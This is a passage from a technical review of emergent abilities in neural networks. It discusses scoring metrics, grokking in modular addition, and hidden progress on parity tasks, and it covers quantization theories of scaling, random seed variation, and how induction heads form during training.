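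In a 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer fell in small models even while their accuracy was still near chance. They could not use this to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

Wei is right about usefulness, since a calculator that gets only most of the digits right is a bad calculator. But that doesn't show whether the ability appeared abruptly. His better argument on that question is that scores on some tasks also jump under measures that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists French–English translation, questions about the periodic table and the conversion of phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling as examples.

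*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested model checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance improved markedly only once a model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level. This threshold was the same whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score.

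Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerns some of the abilities others had reported. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested. That seems fair, because the scoring argument explains many of the original examples, probably including addition, but not all of them.

### Tasks that need every part

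So far, $L$ in the formula $p^L$ has been the number of tokens a scorer requires to be correct, but it can equally be the number of things the task itself requires. A proof with one false step isn't a proof, however leniently it is marked. Partial credit gives a smoother curve for such tasks, but fully correct answers still appear late and then quickly become common.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of an athlete who jumps a little higher every week. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves are of this kind and become smooth when researchers measure gradual progress instead of success or failure. But in a long chain of reasoning, one mistaken step can make the whole chain fail, and often nobody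 knows how to break the task into steps until someone has solved it. Smooth progress on the steps then doesn't help researchers forecast success, because they don't know which steps to measure.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied a task whose steps are known. They trained diffusion models, which are networks that generate images, on pictures of circles and triangles, each red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered only some of the eight combinations, and small blue triangles differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

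Okawa and colleagues found that the models learned to draw combinations of shape, size and colour in order, starting with those closest to the training pictures. The models could draw unfamiliar blue shapes that differed from the training pictures in one property after about 20 passes through the data, but small blue triangles only after about 40. Separate measures of success for shape, size and colour showed that the models learned colour last, which delayed their success on the full combinations. Progress on small blue triangles looked smooth when the researchers averaged the three measures, but sudden when they multiplied them.

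They call the smooth curve misleading, whereas Schaeffer drew the opposite conclusion from much the same arithmetic. They seem right for this task, because a model that draws a small red triangle when asked for a small blue one gets two of the three properties right but still hasn't drawn what was asked for.

A toy calculation in the same paper shows how the effect grows with the number of skills. Suppose a model has a probability $q$ of learning each skill at every time step, never forgets one, and needs $n$ of them. The chance that it has them all by time $t$ is

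$$P = \left(1-(1-q)^t\right)^n$$

With $q = 0.1$, a single skill has a 65% chance of being in place after 10 steps and an 88% chance after 20. The chance that four skills are all in place is 18% after 10 steps and 60% after 20.

If a capability arises this way, the jump is real, but researchers who knew the skills involved could predict it by measuring each one and multiplying. The capability would then not be emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues, who require that nobody could have extrapolated it. This explanation also counts against claim (b), because before the jump the model lacks a skill that the task needs, so a better way of asking should not be enough. Saying that the model already has some of the skills is a much weaker claim. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Okawa and colleagues warn against transferring results directly from their artificial pictures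 to large models, and present multiplication as only a partial explanation of emergence in large models.

### Smooth loss from abrupt skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that every individual skill could appear abruptly as models grow and the overall loss could still fall predictably. People who argue that abilities improve smoothly often cite this predictable fall, but it is compatible with sudden jumps in individual skills.

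They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or doesn't. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first. Larger models have room for more of them. The model also assumes that the usefulness of the quanta follows a power law, so that a random piece of text needs the $k$-th quantum with probability

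$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is now a positive constant. If the loss on a piece of text is $b$ before the model learns the relevant quantum and $a$ afterwards, the average loss of a model with the first $n$ quanta is approximately

$$\text{loss}_n \approx a + C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

with $C$ a constant. This is a smooth power law, of the kind that researchers observe.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 3 before learning and 1 after, and three-digit addition is the 20th skill on the list.

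| Skills learned | Average loss on all text | Loss on additions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 3 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 3 |
| 32 | 1.04 | 1 |

Every doubling roughly halves the distance between the average loss and its minimum of 1. Only about 1 piece of text in 660 requires addition, so learning to add lowers the average by just 0.003. That drop is too small to notice in the first column of losses, even though scores on an addition test would jump suddenly.

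Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd or even, and the choice of bits depends on the subtask. As the networks got larger or trained on more data, they solved more subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, but the average loss across subtasks followed a power law.

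The results are messier in real language models. In the Pythia family, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta. They also say that their theory's riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and that it may be simpler to think of the underlying learning as smooth.

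Later work keeps the idea but questions the details. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to work out how the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of fresh data.

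If quanta exist, claim (b) is false for any skill that consists of a single quantum, because a model below the threshold lacks the skill. The jump could still be predictable. Michaud and colleagues think researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text.

Barak describes experiments on learning a single odd-or-even task, in which the loss fell abruptly although the weights on the relevant bits had been growing more gradually. A sudden drop in loss can therefore follow slow changes inside the network, and a flat loss curve doesn't show that nothing is changing. These experiments concern training time rather than model size.

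### Two hundred runs at every size

All the curves for GPT-3 come from one training run per size. Michaud and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their Pythia results, where an apparent jump on a single token might be noise, and suggested repeating the runs with different seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many different seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

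Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they had the models write their answers backwards and gave them hints that marked which digits belonged together. At every model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed.

At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some models generalising well to the longer numbers, others doing badly, and few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose mostly gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, which is roughly what a researcher with a single run per size is likely to see.

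Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. If someone trains one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes when graphed. But 30% of models at the second size would succeed, so another researcher repeating the experiment could easily find the threshold elsewhere.

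Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact match had created the two clusters. For each answer they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, and then averaged over all the answers:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i \,\text{loss}(x_i)$$

where $X$ is the set of test answers and $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of an answer. They used the worst token because mistakes were rare, so that an average over all tokens would have hidden them. Unlike exact match, this measure has no cut-off at which a small change in probability turns failure into success. The two clusters remained. Schaeffer's argument therefore can't account for them, at least not by itself.

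One change was sudden even with 200 runs. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping eight attention heads in each, and separately varied the number of heads per layer while keeping six layers. In the smallest models, every run failed. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in the first experiment and at two heads per layer in the second, without a slight improvement at long additions across the models as a group beforehand. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at much larger sizes.

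A second task, counting upwards from one number to another, shows how averages can mislead. The experiment used 250 seeds. Over a certain range of widths, the successful runs kept getting better as the models got wider, but fewer runs succeeded, so the average score fell and made larger models look worse at counting.

### The same pattern in a pretrained model

Because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, Zhao and colleagues started with two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different random replacements for each mixture, although an appendix gives the number as 20 for the larger model.

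When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0%. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10%. The loss on MMLU was also bimodal, whereas the loss on general training text had a single smooth peak.

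Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A score near 0% means that a model failed to produce valid answers. The split is therefore mainly between models that relearned the multiple-choice format and models that didn't, and is a poor measure of knowledge of history or law. The failed models may well have kept much of what they knew, since only their top layers were new. The experiment is weaker evidence that knowledge emerges than the name "MMLU" suggests, but it is good evidence that small random differences can determine whether a model acquires a particular skill.

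A run may also fail because the model learned a different rule. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect one, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, which suggests that they followed neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The models that scored 0% had enough capacity to learn a consistent rule, but learned the wrong one.

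These results count against both sides of the dispute over GPT-3. The jumps in individual models can be genuine, since a model either generalises or doesn't, and a smoother score won't always remove the gap. But the capability may be possible at a smaller size than the one at which a particular model jumps. Baherwani and colleagues found the same randomness in when a model acquires an ability during training, and traced it to the learning of particular attention patterns.

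Claim (b) depends on whether "smaller models" means model sizes or individual networks. Some three-layer transformers learned to add longer numbers than they were trained on, so networks of that size can learn to do it. This doesn't show that the networks that failed had a hidden ability. Their answers were poor even on a continuous measure, and the success of another network of the same size shows only what they might have learned with a different seed. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 could have been an unlucky run of a size that often learns addition, or a typical run of a size that rarely does. We can't tell which from OpenAI's published scores, and nobody has trained 200 copies of the model to find out.

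## Modular addition in a small network that generalises late

OpenAI's test scores can't show what the smaller GPT-3 models were computing when they got a sum wrong, but researchers can work this out for a network small enough to analyse in detail. The best-studied example adds two numbers modulo a prime $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing their sum by $p$. For instance, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2.

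The possible questions form a table with $p^2$ entries. Researchers train the network on some entries and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Memorising answers is enough for the training entries but not for the test entries.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described networks in *Grokking* that memorised their training data first and generalised much later. In their most striking example, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached near-perfect accuracy on the training entries within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other entries barely improved until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get close to perfect. They called this late generalisation "grokking".

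Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Each epoch, or pass through the training pairs, was a single step. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

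### Addition as rotation

The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. With the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around it, adding $b$ is a rotation by $b$ places. A sum that goes past 112 continues from 0, so the rotation also gives the remainder. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency $k$. At frequency $k$, adding 1 is a rotation by the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/p$.

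The number $a$ is then at the angle $A = w_k a$, and $b$ at the angle $B = w_k b$. The embedding, which turns the input symbols into vectors, supplies the sine and cosine of both angles. The attention heads and the MLP combine them according to two standard identities:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

The output weights then compare the result with every possible answer $c$, which is at the angle $C = w_k c$:

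$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

This score is 1 when $c$ is the right remainder and lower for every other $c$. The network adds the scores from its frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, at frequency 1. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

$$\cos(9w_1) = (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) = -0.22$$
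$$\sin(9w_1) = (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) = 0.97$$

which is the position of the number 2 on the circle. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

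With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38. With two, it leads by 1.60.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five waves, one at each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in its outputs. When they deleted all other frequencies from the outputs, the loss fell by 70%, so those frequencies were slightly harmful. When they instead removed the directions for these five from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than guessing. The network is a good candidate for emergence as a new level of description, since five waves predict most of its behaviour even though it has over 200,000 weights.

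### What one frequency or one neuron contributes

The example also tests claim (d), that each component holds a fraction of the capability. One frequency was enough to pick out the right answer modulo 7. In exact arithmetic, one would also be enough modulo 113, but by a tiny margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two waves rules it out. Each frequency therefore holds a weak version of the ability, and the contributions add up. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss significantly worse.

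A single neuron in the MLP, by contrast, would do no better than guessing on its own. It affects the output through its activation multiplied by a fixed list of weights, one for each possible answer. Because activations in this network are never negative, the neuron would favour the same answer for every pair of inputs, only more or less strongly, and would be right for about one pair in 113.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how such neurons together produce the right answer in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron has one frequency and contributes a wave that peaks at the right answer, mixed with unwanted waves. The unwanted waves depend on the neuron's phase, which is the position of its peak on the circle. Neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so the unwanted waves largely cancel and the useful ones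 add up. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Even in the ideal case, false peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$, about half as high as the true one.

So claim (d) is roughly true of frequencies and false of neurons. Wimsatt warned about this dependence on how one divides up a system. The claim also fails within a single frequency. The product $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$ equals half of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ plus half of $\cos(w_k(a-b))$, so by itself it depends as much on the difference of the two numbers as on their sum. Only subtracting the product of the sines removes the difference term.

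### The circuit before the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through training and measured in two ways how much of the network's method was in place at each point.

**Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the outputs except the five frequencies and a constant. If it is low, the rotation method already works without interference from the rest of the output.

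**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so the deletion should have little effect on a network that relies on memory but should give one that relies on rotation a high loss.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
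| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary scores hardly changed while the network's answers on the training pairs depended increasingly on rotation. Its answers to unseen pairs improved suddenly afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised part that had been interfering with them. Four more runs with other seeds went through the same phases. All had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they formed the circuit at different times and used different frequencies.

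The restricted loss could overstate the network's ability, because the researchers chose the frequencies with hindsight and the calculation uses the outputs for all pairs at once, so memorised answers might leak into the unseen ones. But the network had already memorised the training pairs by epoch 1,400, and its restricted loss was still high, so the filter can't produce the ability from memorised answers alone. The rise in excluded loss is separate evidence, because it shows that the network came to rely on those frequencies for pairs it had long answered correctly.

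Just before the jump, the network could add unseen pairs when the researchers elicited the ability by deleting the other frequencies, but it mostly failed on an ordinary test. This is a version of claim (c), that a capability is present before something brings it out, though here more training eventually had the same effect as the researchers' filter. It is not evidence for claim (a), that the capability was in the random starting weights. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

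The starting weights do matter. He and colleagues showed that each neuron begins as a random mixture of all frequencies, which then compete as training proceeds. The winner is usually a frequency that starts out relatively strong, with its phases in the neuron's input and output weights already close to the right relation. This explains why different seeds end up with different frequencies. But a head start for one frequency in one neuron is not an ability to add, and the useful arrangement of many neurons comes from training. (Modular addition in networks with frozen random weights is a harder case for this view, and belongs with the evidence on untrained networks.)

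### Hidden progress on parities

In modular addition, the plateau in test scores comes after memorisation. A similar plateau can occur without memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to determine whether the number of 1s at a few hidden positions in a longer string of bits was odd or even. With two hidden positions, this task is XOR. In their main experiments every batch was new, so the networks could not succeed by memorising.

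The task gives almost no feedback, because a guess that includes all but one of the right positions does no better than chance. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly, as if training were a random search that had finally found the right positions.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the random-search explanation. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on the random choice of training examples. Very wide networks also gained less from their width than they would have if they were running many random searches in parallel.

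Training instead gradually amplifies a small difference that is present from the start. For some networks, Barak and colleagues proved that the average gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, initially differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant positions. They also found that the weights moved steadily away from their starting values throughout the plateau. For an idealised network, they proved that the error rate stays at or above 49% for almost all the time before the network succeeds, where guessing gives 50%.

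This is even clearer evidence against claim (a). The researchers picked the hidden positions at random, and the same starting weights could have learned a different set, so the information about which positions mattered came from the data. The weights contained this information well before it affected the score, but not at step 0.

### Why generalisation comes late

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from competition between two ways of fitting the training data. Memorising is easier to reach than the rotation method, but it gets more complicated with every example. The rotation method's complexity doesn't depend on how many pairs the network has to learn. Weight decay favours whichever method achieves the same training loss with smaller weights.

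This account fits what happened when they varied the amount of data. Their network generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the table, but had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%. There was also no delay for addition modulo 401, where 30% of the table is a much larger training set. Barez and colleagues report that a later version of the account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when researchers continue training it on too little data.

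Other researchers explain the delay by the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used this idea to produce grokking on images and language, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives a formula for the wait between memorising and generalising:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

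Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The fraction compares the squared norm of the weights after memorising with the squared norm after generalising. The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed percentage at each step. With Nanda and colleagues' settings ($\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$), weight decay alone would halve the weights in about 690 steps. Across 293 runs on modular arithmetic and parities, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both $\eta$ and $\lambda$.

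Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that a higher weight norm delays generalisation, but found no threshold that the norm must fall below first. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. When the norm was free to change, networks generalised at a norm of about 55. When the researchers held it at that value during training, the median time to generalise was 4,077 steps. It was 1,492 steps with the norm held 15% lower and 13,426 with it held 15% higher. Networks generalised at every norm tested, but researchers who stopped training earlier could have mistaken the delay at high norms for failure. The effect was much weaker in a transformer with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use.

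Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step example didn't use any. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a simple model that shows how this can happen. Its input contains one weak feature that always determines the right answer and many irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the answers in the training set. The model fits the irrelevant features quickly. Without weight decay, the contribution $\theta$ of the useful feature grows roughly as

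$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feature and $q$ depends on the training data. Growth is slow at first because $\theta$ itself is small, and a feature ten times weaker takes about ten times as long. In this model weight decay isn't needed for grokking, and too much of it prevents the model from reaching high test accuracy.

Several causes may therefore produce the same late jump in test accuracy. Miller, O'Neill and Bui even found grokking in linear regression, which has no layers in which a circuit could form (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). The jump is not, by itself, evidence that a hidden algorithm has been forming. In modular addition, that evidence comes from the frequencies inside the network.

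### How far this carries over to large models

Grokking in the strict sense needs a training set small enough to memorise. Nanda and colleagues also trained a small transformer on ordinary five-digit addition. When they gave it new random sums at every step, training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking. The loss on individual digits of the answer still dropped suddenly as the network learned them. When they restricted training to 700 sums, the gap between training and test loss returned.

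Large language models train on far more varied data, and they don't memorise it all at once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no point at which a language model, having memorised most of its training data, began to generalise on most tests. It did find "local" grokking, in which performance on a group of test questions improved some time after the loss on related training data had levelled off. This result shows a delay but doesn't identify a circuit forming during it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) points out that an earlier study of large models tested them only after fine-tuning, which may have contributed to the pattern it found.

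The theories of delayed generalisation are also uncertain outside small tasks. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Khanh and Hoa, 2026) proposes that weight norms also explain emergent abilities in language models, but its experiments cover only modular arithmetic and images. The predicted relation between weight decay and delay did not hold on photographs with misleading coloured borders.

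Measuring hidden progress would be most useful for forecasting a capability before it shows in the scores, but this is hard. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the finished network to find out which frequencies to track, and even then their measures could not predict when the scores would jump. To make such a forecast for a large model, researchers would have to know which circuit to look for before the model could do the task.

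## Attention heads that copy earlier text, and what appears when they form

Researchers know which circuit to look for when studying a language model's ability to repeat earlier text. If a model reads a string of random words twice, it can predict much of the second copy from the first, so it can't be relying on phrases memorised in training. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers.

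### How two heads continue a repetition

An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. All three are vectors. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies to the current position. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

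where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is a key, and the sum runs over all the positions the head can attend to.

A model that has read "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" should predict "Dursley". If we treat each word as one token and ignore the full stop, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each word to the one before it and copies information about that word forward.

| Word | What the previous-token head adds |
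|---|---|
| Mrs | Nothing, since no word comes before it |
| Dursley | Comes after "Mrs" |
| smiled | Comes after "Dursley" |
| Mrs | Comes after "smiled" |

At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches any key marked "comes after Mrs". It therefore attends to "Dursley" and copies it, which makes it more likely to be the next word. The same two steps complete any sequence of the form A B … A with B.

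*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains why a one-layer transformer can't normally do this. In the first layer, a key depends only on the word at its own position, so "Dursley" has the same key whether it follows "Mrs" or "Mr". The head therefore can't search for words that follow "Mrs". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a result that a single layer is enough only if the network is exponentially wider.

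Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous one:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The network learned the value of $s$, between 0 and 1, for each head. This change made one-layer models much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved earlier in training than without it. The previous-token head's specific contribution is therefore to link each word to the one before it, which doesn't help continue a repetition until another head searches for that link.

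### A sudden improvement early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured their in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts text after reading more of it. Their score is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, measured in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats at first, rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed at roughly 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Before the rise, the factor was at most 1.16.

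Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the loss curve for all text, which learning arithmetic would barely affect. Individual predictions changed as expected from copying. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

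This jump appears in the loss, which is continuous, so it does not depend on a pass-or-fail score. It also happens during training, not as models get larger. Apart from the one-layer models, networks of very different sizes ended up with about the same in-context learning score, so small models also had this ability once they had trained for long enough.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest in small attention-only models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from these models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run these ablations on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves. Most of the models were also trained on the same text in the same order, which could have made the timing of the change look more similar across models,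 though some small models trained on different text went through the same change.

Some induction heads do more than literal copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that also attended to the matching word in another language when translating. Another head matched lines of text that followed the same template, putting about 65% of its attention in the right places. These are individual examples. In-context learning can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and Aoyama and colleagues cite later work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes this kind of learning to a different set of heads.

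A network can also use a different method before a sudden gain. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small transformer to label items using examples given earlier in the sequence. Its loss suddenly fell to almost zero as induction circuits formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99%. Before that, first-layer heads reduced the loss directly, but they no longer did so by the end of training. The model's early, partial success was therefore probably not a weak form of induction.

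Attention heads can also suddenly learn skills other than copying. Baherwani and colleagues cite Angelica Chen and colleagues' study of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT's loss dropped abruptly when particular attention heads learned syntactic structure, the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence.

### Moving attention patterns back in time

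Baherwani and colleagues used the Pythia models to test more directly whether attention patterns were the missing part. They gave a model the start of a text and counted the ability as present if the model's most likely next token was correct. For each run that succeeded by the end of training, they searched for the first successful checkpoint by repeatedly testing the middle remaining checkpoint and discarding half, which takes about eight tests instead of 154.

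The search works only if a model keeps an ability after acquiring it. Baherwani and colleagues checked that this held for their tasks, but it isn't always true of induction heads. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that a 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training, when its best induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

The model had to do four tasks: finish a repeated string of numbers (the copying task), complete a repeated word fragment, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The probability of the right answer stayed very low until it jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. But the saved checkpoints after step 512 are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise over several hundred steps would look just as sudden.

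In the patching experiment described earlier, Baherwani and colleagues brought out an ability early by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. A head's output is $SV$, where $S$ contains its attention weights and $V$ its values. They replaced $SV$ in the earlier checkpoint with $S'V$, taking $S'$ from the later one. Each patched head then attended to the same positions as in the later checkpoint, but the values it copied and the rest of the network's processing still came from the earlier one.

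They left out heads whose main change was to attend more to the first token. Replacing fewer than 16 patterns had a smaller effect, so the missing patterns were spread over several heads. In the copying task, two of these heads had at first attended almost evenly to all tokens and later showed the previous-token and copying patterns.

The 16 heads varied from text to text. In the 410-million-parameter models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the top heads for different examples of the copying task, using seven runs that could solve all of them. On average, 23% of the heads in either of two sets were in both, compared with about 5% by chance. In one run the overlap was barely above chance. The models also became able to solve different examples at different times, perhaps because they learned a method separately from when to use it.

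So just before the jump, the model was missing little more than a way to find the relevant earlier words. It was like the XOR network that had both hidden units but lacked one connection to the output.

The experiment is weaker evidence for claim (c), that a trained model has a capability before something brings it out. If that claim is true, a small intervention should work on inputs that weren't used to find it. Here the later model computed the attention patterns from the same text used to test the earlier model, and in a copying task, a pattern that points to the right word supplies much of the answer.

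In a second set of experiments, Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks whose right attention pattern they knew in advance. In one, a transformer had to predict a row of coloured cells from the row before, with each cell depending only on three neighbouring cells. When the rows were 512 cells long, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention toward the right three cells throughout training, it began to improve after about 100 steps. The model still had to learn the remaining computation, but this was easy once its attention was right.

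Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, found the same bottleneck with a different experiment. Dong trained Pythia models with 70 million parameters on ordinary text for so long that adding repeated passages no longer produced induction heads. Replacing the query and key weights with random ones restored the ability to learn in all six runs, even though it erased what those weights had learned. Replacing the value and output weights instead restored it in none. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, so this too suggests that learning where to attend is the hard part.

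### Whether the timing is random

Baherwani and colleagues call the timing of these abilities random in the sense that it varies between runs that differ only in their seed. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, arguing that nothing observable gives advance warning that one part of the induction circuit is about to form.

One study analysed a single attention head that learns to copy the previous token. The head can spread its attention evenly over the text or concentrate it on the previous token. With little training data, even attention is the better compromise between fitting the data and keeping the weights small. As the amount of data grows, copying becomes a competing solution and eventually the better one. With ordinary attention, the best solution then switches from even attention to copying with no intermediate stage. In one experiment,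 this happened at about 300 training sequences, and the loss dropped sharply. With a simplified attention that omits the exponential step, the copying pattern sharpened gradually.

In this theory, a single number, the strength of the copying pattern, is enough to describe the head and predict its loss. This is close to emergence in the sense of a new level of description, and here it also involves a jump.

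The result is narrower than "unpredictable" suggests. The jump occurs between networks trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't directly tell us what someone watching a single training run would see. The theory also predicts where the jump will be. For long sequences of $L$ tokens, the amount of data needed grows roughly as

$$P^* \propto L\,(\ln L)^2$$

Under this formula, going from 25 to 50 tokens about triples the data needed. A researcher who knew the formula and its constants could forecast the jump without seeing any earlier sign of it in the network.

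Aoyama and colleagues did something similar for language models trained on real text, using only the training settings. If $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $C$ the length of each in tokens, they found that induction heads begin to form after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

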